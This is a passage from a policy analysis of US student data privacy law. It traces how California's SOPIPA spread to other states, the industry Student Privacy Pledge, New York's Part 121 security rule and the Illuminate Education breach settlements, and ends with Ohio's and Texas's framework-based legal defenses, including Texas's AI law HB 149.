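California's SOPIPA puts the duties on the companies. Darrell Steinberg, the leader of the state senate, introduced it as SB 1177 in February 2014, and Common Sense Media, a San Francisco non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, helped to draft it. The group's founder, James Steyer, told Herold that many of the industry's major players had tried to "water down" the bill. The legislature amended it six times and then passed it unanimously, despite what Government Technology's *California Legislature Passes Bill to Protect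 K-12 Students' Online Data* called "forceful pushback" from technology companies. The companies did win a provision that lets them use de-identified data, stripped of whatever identifies a student, to improve and market their products.

The two templates address different concerns, state databases in Oklahoma's act and apps in California's. A state can pass both, and Georgia put both into one law in 2015.

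### What SOPIPA requires

California's *SB 1177* (2014) applies to an "operator", meaning anyone who runs a website, online service or app that they designed and marketed for school purposes and that they know is used mainly by schools. The law covers companies even if they have no contract with a school. It exempts general-audience products, even if pupils reach them with a login from a school product.

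An operator may not knowingly do any of four things:

- target advertising at pupils or their parents using information from the product;
- build up a profile of a pupil, except for school purposes;
- sell a pupil's information;
- disclose "covered information", except for listed purposes such as complying with the law, protecting users' safety or passing data to a subcontractor that accepts the same limits by contract.

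Covered information is personally identifiable material that comes from a pupil, a parent or the school, or that the product gathers by itself. The act gives 29 examples, from grades and disability to food purchases and search activity. Operators must also maintain reasonable security and delete a pupil's data when the school or district asks. Parents cannot demand deletion themselves. They also cannot waive the bans, because SOPIPA has no consent mechanism, as the law firm Cooley pointed out in *Student Data Privacy*, a client alert from early 2015.

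The exemptions are broad. A company may use identifiable data to maintain and improve its own product and to adapt lessons to a pupil. It may share data for some kinds of research, and it may advertise educational products to parents as long as it doesn't use pupils' data for the advertising.

The most poorly drafted part of SOPIPA is its ban on targeted advertising, a term the law never defines. The ban covers ads in the operator's own product and ads on other sites, but it is unclear whether the condition that the targeting use information from the product applies to both or only to other sites. For example, a reading app might show a child an ad for a science kit because the child is reading about volcanoes. If the condition applies to both, the ad is probably illegal, since the app knows what the child is reading only because the child is using the app. If it applies only to other sites,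 the ad's legality depends on what "targeted advertising" means, and industry codes don't count an ad based on a single visit as targeted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Online Personal Information Protection Act 101* (2016), a guide for companies, preferred the narrower reading of the ban and warned that the broader one could have a significant economic impact.

SOPIPA also doesn't specify who enforces it or what the penalties are. Because it is in California's business code, the attorney general and local prosecutors would probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, and pupils and parents could sue too, according to the guide. But under that law private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, which is hard to show when the harm is a loss of privacy.

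### How far it spread

In 2014, legislators in 36 states introduced 110 student privacy bills, by the Data Quality Campaign's count, and 21 states passed 24 laws. Most of these dealt with state agencies. In 2015, legislators in 46 states had introduced 182 bills by August, and 15 states had passed 28 laws. Twenty-five states had considered a bill modeled on California's SOPIPA, and ten had enacted one.

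By late 2016, 33 states had introduced their own versions of SOPIPA or a similar bill, but far fewer had passed one. THE Journal's *New Report Explains Student Privacy under SOPIPA and Similar Regs*, from that time, gives the often-quoted figures that 33 states had such versions and that 35 states had passed 73 student privacy laws since 2013.

The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *Privacy Bills by State Chart* is the most useful list of enacted laws. It runs to 2018 and labels each law by type. Eight states appear with Oklahoma's act, namely Oklahoma itself, six states that copied it in 2014, and Georgia, which copied it in 2015. The chart shows no later copies. It lists SOPIPA-type laws in 24 states and the District of Columbia. A later table by the Future of Privacy Forum adds Montana, New Jersey, Vermont and Florida, bringing the total to 28 states and the District. The dates of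 these laws can be used to calculate the adoption hazard for each year, which is the share of states without such a law that passed one that year.

| Year | Jurisdictions at risk | Adoptions | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 51 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2015 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 2016 | 40 | 9 | 0.23 |
| 2017 | 31 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 2018 | 27 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 2019 | 26 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 2020 | 25 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 2021–22 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
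| 2023 | 23 | 1 | 0.04 |

Two-thirds of the states that copied California's student privacy law, SOPIPA, did so in 2015 or 2016. The ten that acted in 2015 did so before anyone had seen the law's results, since it took effect on January 1, 2016. New York likewise followed California's SB 53 before that law's results were known.

The number of states that copied California's law depends on what counts as a copy. The Parent Coalition applies the term loosely, while the Future of Privacy Forum named only 19 states besides California in a 2020 article. That article left out Illinois, whose Student Online Personal Protection Act has almost the same title as California's. Both organizations have a stake in the subject, because the Parent Coalition is a parents' campaign and the Forum co-wrote the industry's pledge, but they agree on 18 states.

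California's changes to SOPIPA do not carry over to the laws that Arkansas and Arizona copied from it. California extended SOPIPA's protections to preschools in 2016 and later renamed it the K-12 Pupil Online Personal Information Protection Act. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1159* (2025) proposed to amend it again.

### What the copies kept, cut and added

Arkansas's *Student Online Personal Information Protection Act* (2015) copied even the title of California's law. Arizona's *Student data privacy; definitions* (2017) is a later version of the California law.

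| Feature | California, 2014 | Arkansas, 2015 | Arizona, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four bans | Yes | Yes | Yes, and no renting of data |
| Definition of targeted advertising | None | Leaves out ads based on the current visit | Leaves out ads based on the current visit |
| Consent that lifts a ban | None | For ads, profiles and disclosure | For sales by testing companies |
| Examples of protected data | 29 | 21 | 29 |
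| Notice before a change of privacy policy | No | No | Yes |
| Enforcer named | No | No | Attorney general |

The most important change in Arkansas is the consent clause. A company that gives "clear and conspicuous notice" may target ads at a pupil, build a profile or disclose data if the school, the parent *or the pupil* agrees. A child could therefore lift three of the four bans with a click. The eight kinds of data missing from the list, including criminal records, disabilities and text messages, probably matter less, because the list only gives examples.

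Arkansas also changed the meaning of one passage, perhaps by accident. In California, a company may disclose data for school purposes only if the recipient doesn't pass it on, except to make the product work in that pupil's classroom or school. Arkansas folded the exception into the main rule, so the limit on the recipient became a second permission for the company, which may disclose data for school purposes *or* to improve how things work in the classroom. Arkansas's definition of an operator covers only websites that are "Operating at capacity". This is almost certainly a garbled copy of a phrase like "operating in that capacity", meaning that a company counts as an operator only while it is acting as one. Read literally, the Arkansas law would exempt any website with room for more users.

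That phrase and the consent clause both appear in a marked-up copy of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1177* (2014) in the Oregon legislature's files. An unnamed editor added the consent clause, which is nearly identical to Arkansas's, along with a definition of targeted advertising, permission for "recommendation engines" that suggest further lessons, and permission to disclose data to "protect against liability". All of these are in the Arkansas law. For a hearing on February 26, 2015, the Oregon Legislature (2015) lists an amendment from the State Privacy and Security Coalition, an industry group, and the marked-up text may well be that amendment. In any case, Arkansas's drafters seem to have worked from a version of California's law already edited in companies' favor. A text-comparison program would probably have paired Arkansas with California and missed the intermediate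 draft.

Oregon's attorney general, Ellen Rosenblum, had asked for a bill modeled on SOPIPA without an "opt out loophole" for parents, according to testimony in the Oregon Legislature's files. Legislative staff recorded the consent option and recommendation engines as points of dispute. The law Oregon passed allows recommendation engines.

Arizona's drafters kept more of California's text, including all 29 kinds of data, but they also used several of the edits from the Oregon document, such as the liability exception. They left out the general consent clause. They combined the two halves of the advertising ban into one sentence with one condition, which, together with the definition, removes most of the ambiguity in the original. Unlike SOPIPA, Arizona's law also requires each district to adopt a technology policy and tell parents that they can keep their child off technology that may share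 covered information with an operator.

Arizona's exception for testing companies lets "national assessment providers" sell or rent data, with written consent from a parent or pupil, to connect pupils with colleges, scholarships or jobs. Other states made similar exceptions. Virginia exempted college and career readiness tests from its law in 2016, and Utah added an exception for testing companies in 2017 and revoked it in 2018.

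Connecticut kept changing its student privacy law after copying SOPIPA's bans. Its 2016 act combined those bans with rules for school contracts and a duty to notify people of data breaches. The legislature delayed the act in 2017. In 2018 it ordered a standard set of privacy terms for use in contracts and, by the Parent Coalition's reading, weakened the rules on transparency and deletion.

### Why companies came to like California's text

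Companies fought California's SB 1177 in 2014, but by 2016 the industry hoped other states would not deviate too far from it. Brendan Desetti of the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, told Breitenbach that similar laws help companies comply across state lines. This is an example of the competition mechanism, except that companies gain more directly from uniformity than governments do.

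The alternatives to SOPIPA were also worse for the companies. Florida had banned schools from collecting biometric data in 2014, and an SIIA official complained to Herold that the ban might cover language software that records pupils' voices. Louisiana's 2014 law limited data sharing so tightly that the state soon faced what the Data Quality Campaign called "widespread and disruptive consequences". SOPIPA bans only a few commercial practices, which many school software companies said they already avoided. A spokesman for Amplify, one such company, told Herold that the law set standards "that we already live up to".

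The industry, though, often supported versions of California's law with some of the corrections described above. The firm Cooley observed in *Student Data Privacy*, an October 2015 alert, that the new laws tended to address companies' complaints about SOPIPA. Maryland's law, for instance, covered only companies with a school contract, which would exclude an app that a teacher downloads without one. Cooley noted that parents may see a loophole in a provision that gives companies certainty.

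Reidenberg went further, telling Breitenbach that laws aimed at marketing leave out most of what good data practice involves, such as how long a company keeps data, whether parents know who is using it, and how they can correct mistakes. All three subjects appear in the industry's own pledge.

### The Student Privacy Pledge

The Future of Privacy Forum and SIIA wrote the Pledge in 2014. It contained about a dozen commitments and took effect on January 1, 2015. Signers promised not to sell students' information, not to use it for behavioral advertising and not to build profiles except for authorized purposes. A comparison by Leong (2021), then of the Future of Privacy Forum, shows that these promises overlap heavily with SOPIPA's bans. Signers also made promises that SOPIPA does not require, including plain explanations of what data they collect, notice before changing their privacy policies,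 and access and correction for families. They agreed not to keep data longer than needed, whereas SOPIPA requires deletion only if a school asks.

In other respects the Pledge was weaker than SOPIPA. It bound only the companies that signed it, and it let them profile a student if the student or a parent authorized it. Its advertising promise covered ads aimed at students, while SOPIPA also protects parents.

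Companies that signed the Pledge took on a legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can use consumer protection law against businesses that deceive the public. A company that has promised nothing may be free to sell the data it holds if no privacy law applies. If it has publicly promised not to sell the data and then does, the government can sue it for deception. The Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Student Privacy Pledge Bolsters Legal Requirements*, the 2020 article that lists the state laws modeled on SOPIPA, explains that such cases would be much harder to bring without the Pledge. It adds that many school districts based their contracts on the Pledge and could enforce those contracts themselves.

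The Pledge had 275 signers by mid-2016, including Apple and Google, and 436 by 2020. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized it in 2016 and again in 2021, after a revision. In the 2021 post, lead author Rob Ferrari objected to several parts of the wording. A company that marketed a product to schools could sign, then argue that the promises didn't cover a product it had not also designed for schools. The Pledge exempted de-identified data without defining it, so a company might claim to have de-identified a profile by replacing the child's name with a number. Many commitments did not apply if the school consented, which it could do without asking parents.

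Ferrari's strongest point was that none of the 66 consumer privacy cases the FTC had reviewed since the start of 2018 was mainly about student privacy. Companies may not worry much about breaking a pledge that the government could enforce but doesn't.

The Future of Privacy Forum had already answered some of these criticisms in its 2020 article. It reviewed each applicant's privacy policy before accepting it, and wrote that nearly every applicant had to change its policies or practices to get in. It replied that most state laws also exclude products for the general public, which is correct for SOPIPA and the copies above. It argued that expelling a company would leave pupils worse off, because the company would no longer be making any promise about future data, though it later removed one signer, Illuminate Education, after a large data breach. The argument against expulsion has some merit,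 but it also means that signers had little reason to fear discipline from the Forum.

If the 2020 article is right about applicants, the Pledge probably had most of its effect when companies signed it, since a lawyer then had to check the company's policy against a list of requirements. Nobody outside the organization seems to have measured that effect. The FTC's inaction doesn't settle the matter, since it could mean that companies kept their promises or that nobody checked.

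### Did the Pledge become law?

The Future of Privacy Forum retired the Pledge on April 25, 2025. Its notice, *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025), explains that more than 40 states had by then passed student privacy laws that apply to education technology companies, and that these laws "codify many Pledge principles". John Verdi, a senior vice president at the Forum, told Mollenkamp (*Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away*, 2025) that the Pledge had served its purpose and was not built for the problems that AI raises. Signers remain bound for data they collected as members.

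The notice correctly describes many state laws as requiring what the Pledge promised. But California's law came before the Pledge and did not grow out of it, though readers could easily infer from the notice that the Pledge came first and led to the state laws.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Oklahoma passes its act |
| February 20, 2014 | Steinberg introduces SB 1177 in California |
| April 2014 | inBloom announces that it will close |
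| September 29, 2014 | California's governor signs SB 1177 |
| October 2014 | The Future of Privacy Forum and SIIA announce the Pledge |
| January 1, 2015 | The Pledge takes effect |
| January 21, 2015 | Washington legislators introduce a bill with wording close to the Pledge's |
| January 1, 2016 | SOPIPA takes effect |

SB 1177 was introduced more than seven months before the Pledge appeared and was already law. Companies that signed in October 2014 and did business in California were promising, in part, to do what the state would soon require.

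The industry may have hoped the Pledge would prevent laws in other states. A trade group co-wrote it while legislators in most states were looking at student data, and Desetti was still pointing to it in 2016 when a reporter asked him about regulation. But the evidence for this aim is thin. The Future of Privacy Forum has consistently described the Pledge as a complement to legislation, and SIIA spoke well of SOPIPA within days of its signing. If the aim was to stop new laws, it failed, because ten states passed laws like SOPIPA in 2015. The industry may have wanted some influence over what those laws would look like, which fits the evidence better, though no document confirms it.

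The Pledge's wording is easiest to find in Washington State's statute. *House Bill 1495* (2015), which its sponsors called the student user privacy in education rights act, or SUPER act, first came before the legislature three weeks after the Pledge took effect. It uses the Pledge's terms, such as "school service provider" and "student personal information", where California's law uses "operator" and "covered information". Both the Pledge and the bill call for a comprehensive program to protect the "security, privacy, confidentiality, and integrity" of the data. The bill also includes the Pledge's promises on notice, access and correction. Either the drafters worked from the Pledge or both texts came from a common draft. Microsoft testified in favor of the Senate's companion bill, which passed that chamber 49 to 0.

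Washington's bill picked up material from SOPIPA as it was amended. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Senate Bill 5419* (2015), the text as the Senate amended it, has SOPIPA's exemptions for app stores and general-audience products, along with several of the permissions in Oregon's marked-up document. Like the Pledge, the introduced House bill barred companies from knowingly keeping data longer than the school had authorized. The engrossed bill drops that limit and instead requires companies to delete data when a school asks, as SOPIPA does.

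Three more of the ten states that acted in 2015, Maine, Nevada and Virginia, seem to have followed Washington's pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's table describes their laws in nearly the same terms, with duties to explain data practices, give notice of changes and allow correction. The Parent Coalition and most counts label all four laws SOPIPA. So the Pledge's promises probably did become law in about four states that year, but under the name of the California statute that came before the Pledge.

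The Future of Privacy Forum also borrowed from SOPIPA when it revised the Pledge in 2020, adopting the law's definition of the data that signers promised to protect. Ferrari found this odd because the organization had earlier complained that the law was hard to apply, since it does not define "personally identifiable information."

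## Student data security: New York's mandatory standard and shared district contracts

California's student privacy law, SOPIPA, requires companies to maintain reasonable security but does not say what that involves. New York's regulation is more specific, making a voluntary federal cybersecurity framework the standard for every school district in the state. Elsewhere, districts wrote such frameworks into their contracts with software companies and shared the contracts with other districts. Illuminate Education, which was bound by both the regulation and such contracts, lost millions of pupils' records to hackers in the winter of 2021–22. The cases that followed are the best evidence of which security promises enforcers can use.

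### New York's regulation

New York's legislature passed Education Law 2-d in spring 2014, as inBloom was collapsing. The act required the state's education commissioner to set standards for schools' data security and privacy policies, and choosing them took almost six years. D'Agati (2020) describes the process in *Proposed Adoption of Part 121 to the Regulations of the Commissioner*, a memo to the Board of Regents, which oversees the state's schools. An advisory council of parents, teachers' groups, industry advocates and technical experts started work in 2017, and one of its workgroups was responsible for recommending a standard. The education department then held 14 public forums and three rounds of written comment. The Regents adopted the regulation, Part 121, on January 13, 2020, according to the New York State Education Department's *Part 121 of the Regulations of the Commissioner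 of Education*.

The department chose NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST wrote for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. It sorts security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and, like the AI RMF, lets each organization decide how much risk to accept. Some states offer legal protection to businesses that follow such a framework, but New York made this one compulsory.

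Part 121 requires a district to publish a policy that "aligns with the NIST CSF" and a vendor to "adopt technologies, safeguards and practices that align with" it. Read literally, these provisions require only the vendor to follow the framework in practice. But the regulation also calls the framework "the standard for data security and privacy for educational agencies", so a district would be unwise to assume that publishing a policy is enough.

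Part 121 doesn't define alignment, and the framework has no pass mark. The regulation's other duties are easier to check:

| Subject | District | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Take steps to collect less, and never sell it or use it for marketing | Use it only as the contract allows, and never sell it or use it for marketing |
| Contracts | Publish a parents' bill of rights and attach it to every vendor contract | Supply a security and privacy plan that the district accepts |
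| Staff | Name a data protection officer and train staff every year | Limit access to those who need it |
| Encryption | State in each contract's supplement how encryption will protect the data | Encrypt data in motion and at rest |
| Breaches | Tell the state within 10 days and families within 60 | Tell the district within 7 days and pay for notifying families |

Part 121 is stricter in some ways than California's law, SOPIPA. It counts click-through terms as contracts, so it covers an app that a teacher downloads without asking anyone. It treats using students' data to improve a company's own product as a forbidden commercial purpose, though SOPIPA allows it. In 2019 the department dropped a draft clause that would have let a company use data for a service that a parent had requested and consented to.

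A school photography company complained that the strict rules had made schools nervous about handing over class lists for picture day. The department left the text unchanged and promised guidance.

Vendors face civil penalties, including up to $10 for each person affected if they fail to report a breach, subject to an overall cap. The state's chief privacy officer can also bar a vendor from student data for up to five years, and the ban can cover the whole state if the vendor was reckless. Part 121 sets no fines for districts, but the officer can inspect a district's records and order it to assess its risks.

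New York named a specific edition of the framework, version 1.1, which NIST replaced with version 2.0 in February 2024. The department proposed switching to version 2.0 in September 2025. *Proposed Amendment of Sections 121.1, 121.4, and 121.5 of the Regulations* (Morton-Bentley, 2025) gives a planned effective date of February 2026, with district policies to follow by September. New York's schools therefore spent at least two years tied to an outdated edition. Naming the edition settles which text is binding, but the state needs a new rulemaking to adopt each NIST revision.

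### A contract that other districts can join

A district in a state without such a rule can ask for security terms in its contracts, but few small districts have a lawyer to negotiate them. A company that sells nationwide could also face different demands from more than 13,000 districts. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, which brings together districts, state agencies and software companies, began with a shared set of clauses. According to *National Data Privacy Agreement v2* (2025), a guide from Access 4 Learning Community, the non-profit that runs the consortium, states then wanted their own versions. Thirteen states' agreements were so similar that the consortium assigned a team to write a national one.

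Jeff Wallis, technology director of a Vermont district, attached his district's 2023 agreement with the design software company Corel to his *Testimony to the Vermont House Commerce Committee* (Wallis, 2026). The agreement bans selling student data or using it for targeted advertising. Corel must report a breach within 72 hours of confirming it, and the district may audit Corel's security once a year. The definition of student data includes food purchases, search activity and text messages. These examples all come from SOPIPA, so part of the California statute reached Vermont as contract language.

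The agreement requires Corel to follow a recognized cybersecurity framework, chosen from a list that includes NIST's, international standards, and the Defense Department's certification for its contractors. New Hampshire's supplement to the same agreement goes further, setting out 23 measures, such as limiting failed log-in attempts. A vendor can instead comply with one of seven named standards, but it then has to show the district its certification.

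The agreement spreads through a clause called the general offer of terms, which works like this:

1. A district and a company sign the full agreement.
2. The company also signs a page called Exhibit E, which offers the same privacy terms to other districts.
3. Another district signs its acceptance on that page and sends it to the company, and the terms then bind both of them.

The general offer of terms does not cover price. In the Corel agreement it lasts three years, and Corel may withdraw it sooner if privacy law or its product changes materially. The Law Insider contract database page *Common use of GENERAL OFFER OF TERMS Clause in Contracts* lists 4,750 contracts with identical wording for this clause. Researchers who compare AI bills find far less copying.

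Version 1 allowed a company to sign the agreement without making the general offer. The standard form of version 2 requires the offer. The parties can change the standard clauses, but they must list every change in a separate exhibit. The general offer is then available only if the state's alliance of districts has approved the changes or left such decisions to districts. Otherwise, the company must sign with each district individually. The guide also advises members not to circulate editable copies. These rules discourage districts from writing their own terms. A district can negotiate stricter terms for itself, but it may then be unable to extend them to other districts through the general offer.

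The Student Data Privacy Consortium reports participating districts in 40 states and more than 222,000 standard agreements since 2016. Wallis put the number above 275,000. *Privacy Shouldn't Depend on District Size or Zip Code*, from the Washington State school cooperative WSIPC, gives 131,000. Different dates and counting rules may explain the gap. All three totals include districts that joined an existing agreement, so they measure how far the contract has spread, not how many agreements were negotiated.

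The consortium also estimates that its agreements have saved $111 million, assuming that every agreement spared the district and the company one hour of legal work each, at $250 an hour. Many districts would probably have accepted the company's terms without paying a lawyer, so the real saving is likely smaller.

Connecticut and Illinois have put contracts of this kind into their statutes. Connecticut's 2018 standard privacy terms are a uniform addendum that a district can attach to a vendor's contract. Illinois amended its Student Online Personal Protection Act in 2019, and since July 2021 a company has needed a written agreement with a school before receiving students' data. Districts must post these agreements online. Both states require security that meets or exceeds industry standards but don't name a standard, so a voluntary framework could serve as evidence, as it might in a negligence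 case.

### The Illuminate Education breach

Illuminate sold software that schools use to track attendance, grades and behavior. In 2016 it signed the Student Privacy Pledge, promising a "comprehensive security program". Its contracts with New York districts were more specific. They required Illuminate to encrypt student data, automatically shut down departed employees' accounts and keep access keys out of its source code, according to the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement that the company signed in 2025.

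The state found that Illuminate broke all three promises, a finding the company neither admitted nor denied. A security contractor had warned Illuminate in January 2020 and again in February 2021 that inactive accounts and passwords that never expired posed a high risk on one of its internal servers. In late December 2021 attackers tried five stolen access keys on Illuminate's cloud storage. The fifth, which belonged to an employee who had left years earlier, worked, and the attackers copied hundreds of unencrypted database backups. A monitoring tool had logged 44 suspicious events by January 2, but Illuminate did not review them until after it discovered the attack. The FTC later put the number of students affected at 10.1 million and alleged that the company took nearly two years to notify some districts.

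The Future of Privacy Forum reviewed Illuminate's compliance with the Pledge and removed the company from it in August 2022. *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge* explains that the company would not state that it had encrypted all student data. The Forum referred the case to the FTC and to the attorneys general of California and New York. One of the commitments it cited was the promise to "comply with applicable laws", and the law it named was New York's, which requires encryption. In this instance a voluntary pledge took its content from a binding rule, the reverse of a voluntary framework becoming law.

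Three states announced settlements on November 6, 2025, more than three years later. They were the first enforcement actions under the California and Connecticut student privacy laws and the second major action under New York's, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025). The figures come from the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025).

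| State | Students affected | Payment | Payment per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3 million | $3.25 million | $1.08 |
| New York | 1.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.00 |
| Connecticut | 28,610 | $150,000 | $5.24 |

In the same press release, California's attorney general said the breach compromised the sensitive data of more than 434,000 students in his state. By that count, California received about $7.50 per student.

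New York's settlement cites the state regulation's requirements for encryption, limits on internal access, reasonable safeguards, prompt notice of a breach and compliance with districts' own policies. It does not cite the clause that requires vendors to align with the NIST framework, most likely because it is easy to prove that a file was unencrypted and harder to prove misalignment with a framework that sets no threshold for compliance. The framework may have counted indirectly, since districts' policies must align with it, but the settlement doesn't include that argument.

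New York also found that Illuminate had violated the state's law against deceptive business practices, and it quoted the Pledge and the blog post in its findings. The Future of Privacy Forum had said the Pledge would work this way. But New York could also rely on the contracts and Part 121, so the case does not show whether the Pledge alone would have been enough.

The settlement made some voluntary practices binding on Illuminate. The company must follow Amazon's published advice on managing access keys wherever feasible, or use an equivalent, widely adopted industry measure. It must also fix serious vulnerabilities within 30 days, give districts a way to have student data deleted, and pay for four annual reports from an outside auditor.

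The FTC, which Ferrari had criticized in 2021 for its inaction on student privacy, announced its own complaint against Illuminate in December 2025, based on the company's contracts and on website claims such as protecting "your data like it's our own". After public comment, it finalized a stronger order in June 2026. EPIC, a privacy group that had asked for tighter limits on data collection, reports in *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) that the FTC accepted many of its suggestions. The FTC says the final order bars Illuminate from collecting personal data that it does not reasonably need. The FTC announced no payment, but each violation of a final order can bring a penalty of up to $51,744.

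### Whether districts can keep up

Illuminate's contracts already banned several of the practices that exposed the data. Stricter wording would have done little for those districts unless somebody had checked the company's compliance, which takes staff and money. Wallis's district uses more than 110 software tools. It belongs to Vermont's alliance for free and also pays a non-profit $1 per student each year to negotiate agreements and watch for breaches and changed terms. He told legislators that not all Vermont districts have the same oversight. WSIPC writes that a small rural district in Washington now has the same foundational protections as a large one. That is a fair description of the contract, but a district with nobody to audit a vendor gains little from the right to do so.

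CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, surveyed 401 of them between June and September 2024 for its *2025 National Student Data Privacy Report Part One* (2025). When asked about barriers to better privacy practices, 60 percent named time and staffing, nearly half said they needed guidance on federal or state law, and 36 percent named money. Among those responsible for their district's privacy program, roughly three-quarters had job descriptions that did not mention privacy, and about one in six had received no privacy training.

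These are leaders' own accounts from across the country, so they cannot show what share of New York's districts comply with Part 121, but they suggest where compliance would be hardest. New York requires a data protection officer with suitable knowledge and training but lets districts give the job to an employee who already has another one. Its rule on click-through terms depends on districts knowing which apps teachers use, and 69 percent of CoSN's respondents were very or extremely concerned that they could not control the influx of free and cheap classroom tools.

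In an announcement about Indiana, CoSN argues that a state can make large gains in student privacy "without mandates or large budgets", through a clear framework and mentoring between districts. CoSN was promoting its own program, so the claim needs outside confirmation. By contrast, Ohio's 2025 budget law required every district to adopt a cybersecurity program in line with generally accepted best practices by September 30, according to MeriTalk SLG, a news site on state and local government technology. Wallis suggested that Vermont could require all districts to use the consortium's model agreement and also pay the $1 per student for privacy reviews, to help districts enforce the agreement.

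## Texas: following a framework as a legal defense

New York required schools and their vendors to follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Ohio's earlier law, the Data Protection Act of 2018, instead rewards businesses that follow a recognized cybersecurity framework by giving them a defense when someone sues them over a data breach. In 2025 Texas applied a similar idea to AI, but its defense is much narrower than Ohio's.

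### Ohio's template

When hackers steal customers' data, the customers can sue the company that held it for negligence, and the case depends largely on whether the company's security was reasonable. Ohio was the first state to give companies a set way to win that argument, according to a *Client Alert* from the law firm Vorys. To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, other NIST standards or the international ISO 27000 family. Companies such as hospitals and banks can rely on the federal security rules that already bind them. How much a program must include depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools.

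A company that meets these conditions has an affirmative defense against tort claims (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence) that poor security caused a data breach. The defense does not cover breach-of-contract claims. Vorys warned that it may also be hard to prove, because NIST's frameworks have no standard certification process.

Several states copied Ohio's design, and some changed the reward. Utah in 2021 and Iowa in 2023 kept the affirmative defense. Connecticut's 2021 law only bars courts from adding punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the losses it caused, and it does not protect grossly negligent companies. Texas's SB 2610, a 2025 law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, offers similar protection from punitive damages. Suppose a shop's customers lose $300,000 in a breach and a jury would add $200,000 in punitive damages. A successful defense in Ohio would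 save the shop the whole $500,000, while Connecticut's rule would save it $200,000.

### How Texas cut its AI bill

Texas's AI law began much closer to Colorado's 2024 act. An early draft, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, counted an AI system as high-risk if it made or contributed to an important decision about a consumer. The bill that state representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced as HB 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, covered only systems that carried more weight in the decision than any other factor. It would have required developers and deployers of those systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination, and deployers to assess each system's impact every year.

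HB 1709 relied heavily on NIST's Generative AI Profile, the 2024 companion to the AI RMF. The bill would have required companies to write a risk management policy that was reasonable in light of the profile, and developers to report performance on measures taken from it. Developers would also have had to keep training data records consistent with one of the profile's suggested actions, GV-1.2-007, which would have made that suggestion a duty under Texas law.

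Most of this was gone by the time the bill's replacement, HB 149, passed under the same title. Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 on June 22, 2025, according to Plural Policy's bill-tracking page, *HB 149* (2025). Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In a message from the Office of the Texas Governor, Abbott wrote that he was signing the bill because it was unclear what federal law would end up being.

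| Subject | HB 1709 | HB 149, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | Ban on intentional discrimination only |
| Impact assessments | Every year | None |
| Risk management policy | Required, with NIST's profile as one yardstick | None |
| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for government bodies |
| Consumers' rights | Explanation and appeal | Complaint to the attorney general |
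| Time to correct a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Fine for a curable violation left uncorrected | $50,000 to $100,000, or more for a banned use | $10,000 to $12,000 |

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as HB 149 is officially titled, is mainly a list of bans, and most of them depend on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system:

- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group;
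- with the sole intent of infringing someone's constitutional rights;
- in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime;
- with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes.

The act also bans chatbots that intentionally simulate sexual conversation while posing as a child. It limits government bodies' use of biometric data to identify people. Government bodies must tell consumers, and health care providers must tell patients, when they are dealing with an AI system.

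The intent requirement matters most for discrimination. If a hiring system rejects far more women than men, that difference alone does not prove a violation. Under HB 1709, a company could have broken the law by carelessly ignoring a foreseeable difference of this kind.

HB 1709's annual assessment had to describe a system's purpose, data, performance measures, known limitations and monitoring after release. HB 149 keeps a very similar list, but as information the attorney general may request after receiving a complaint. It does not require companies to prepare the document in advance, though a company that keeps no records will struggle to answer.

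Another provision seems to have carried over from HB 1709 to HB 149 through a drafting accident. HB 1709 presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it had carried out its duties under the bill. HB 149 presumes that everyone used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", but nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care, so the presumption has almost nothing to apply to. A text-comparison program would still count the two sentences as a match.

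### The wording of the defense

Fryc describes the Texas provision as an affirmative defense for companies that comply with the NIST framework. The wording is narrower than that. In a case brought by the attorney general, a defendant "may not be found liable" if someone else used its system in a banned way, or if the defendant "discovers a violation of this chapter through" one of these routes:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes that a violation has occurred;
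- testing, including red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave;
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- "an internal review process", if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" for AI.

Under this provision, a company has a defense only if it discovers its violation, so following the profile is not enough. A company that discovers the violation by testing has a defense whether or not it follows the profile. The profile matters only to a company that relies on internal review. The act does not define where internal review ends and testing begins, so a well-advised company would probably call its review a test.

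The provision also doesn't require the company to correct a violation it finds, or to find it before the attorney general does. A court might read both requirements into the provision, since the defense would otherwise protect a company that found a violation and continued it.

The profile HB 149 names is about generative AI, so it is a poor fit for a system that scores loan applicants. The act seems to have inherited this mismatch from HB 1709. The lender could presumably rely on the AI RMF itself as another recognized framework, but the act does not specify who has to recognize one.

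### How a case might go

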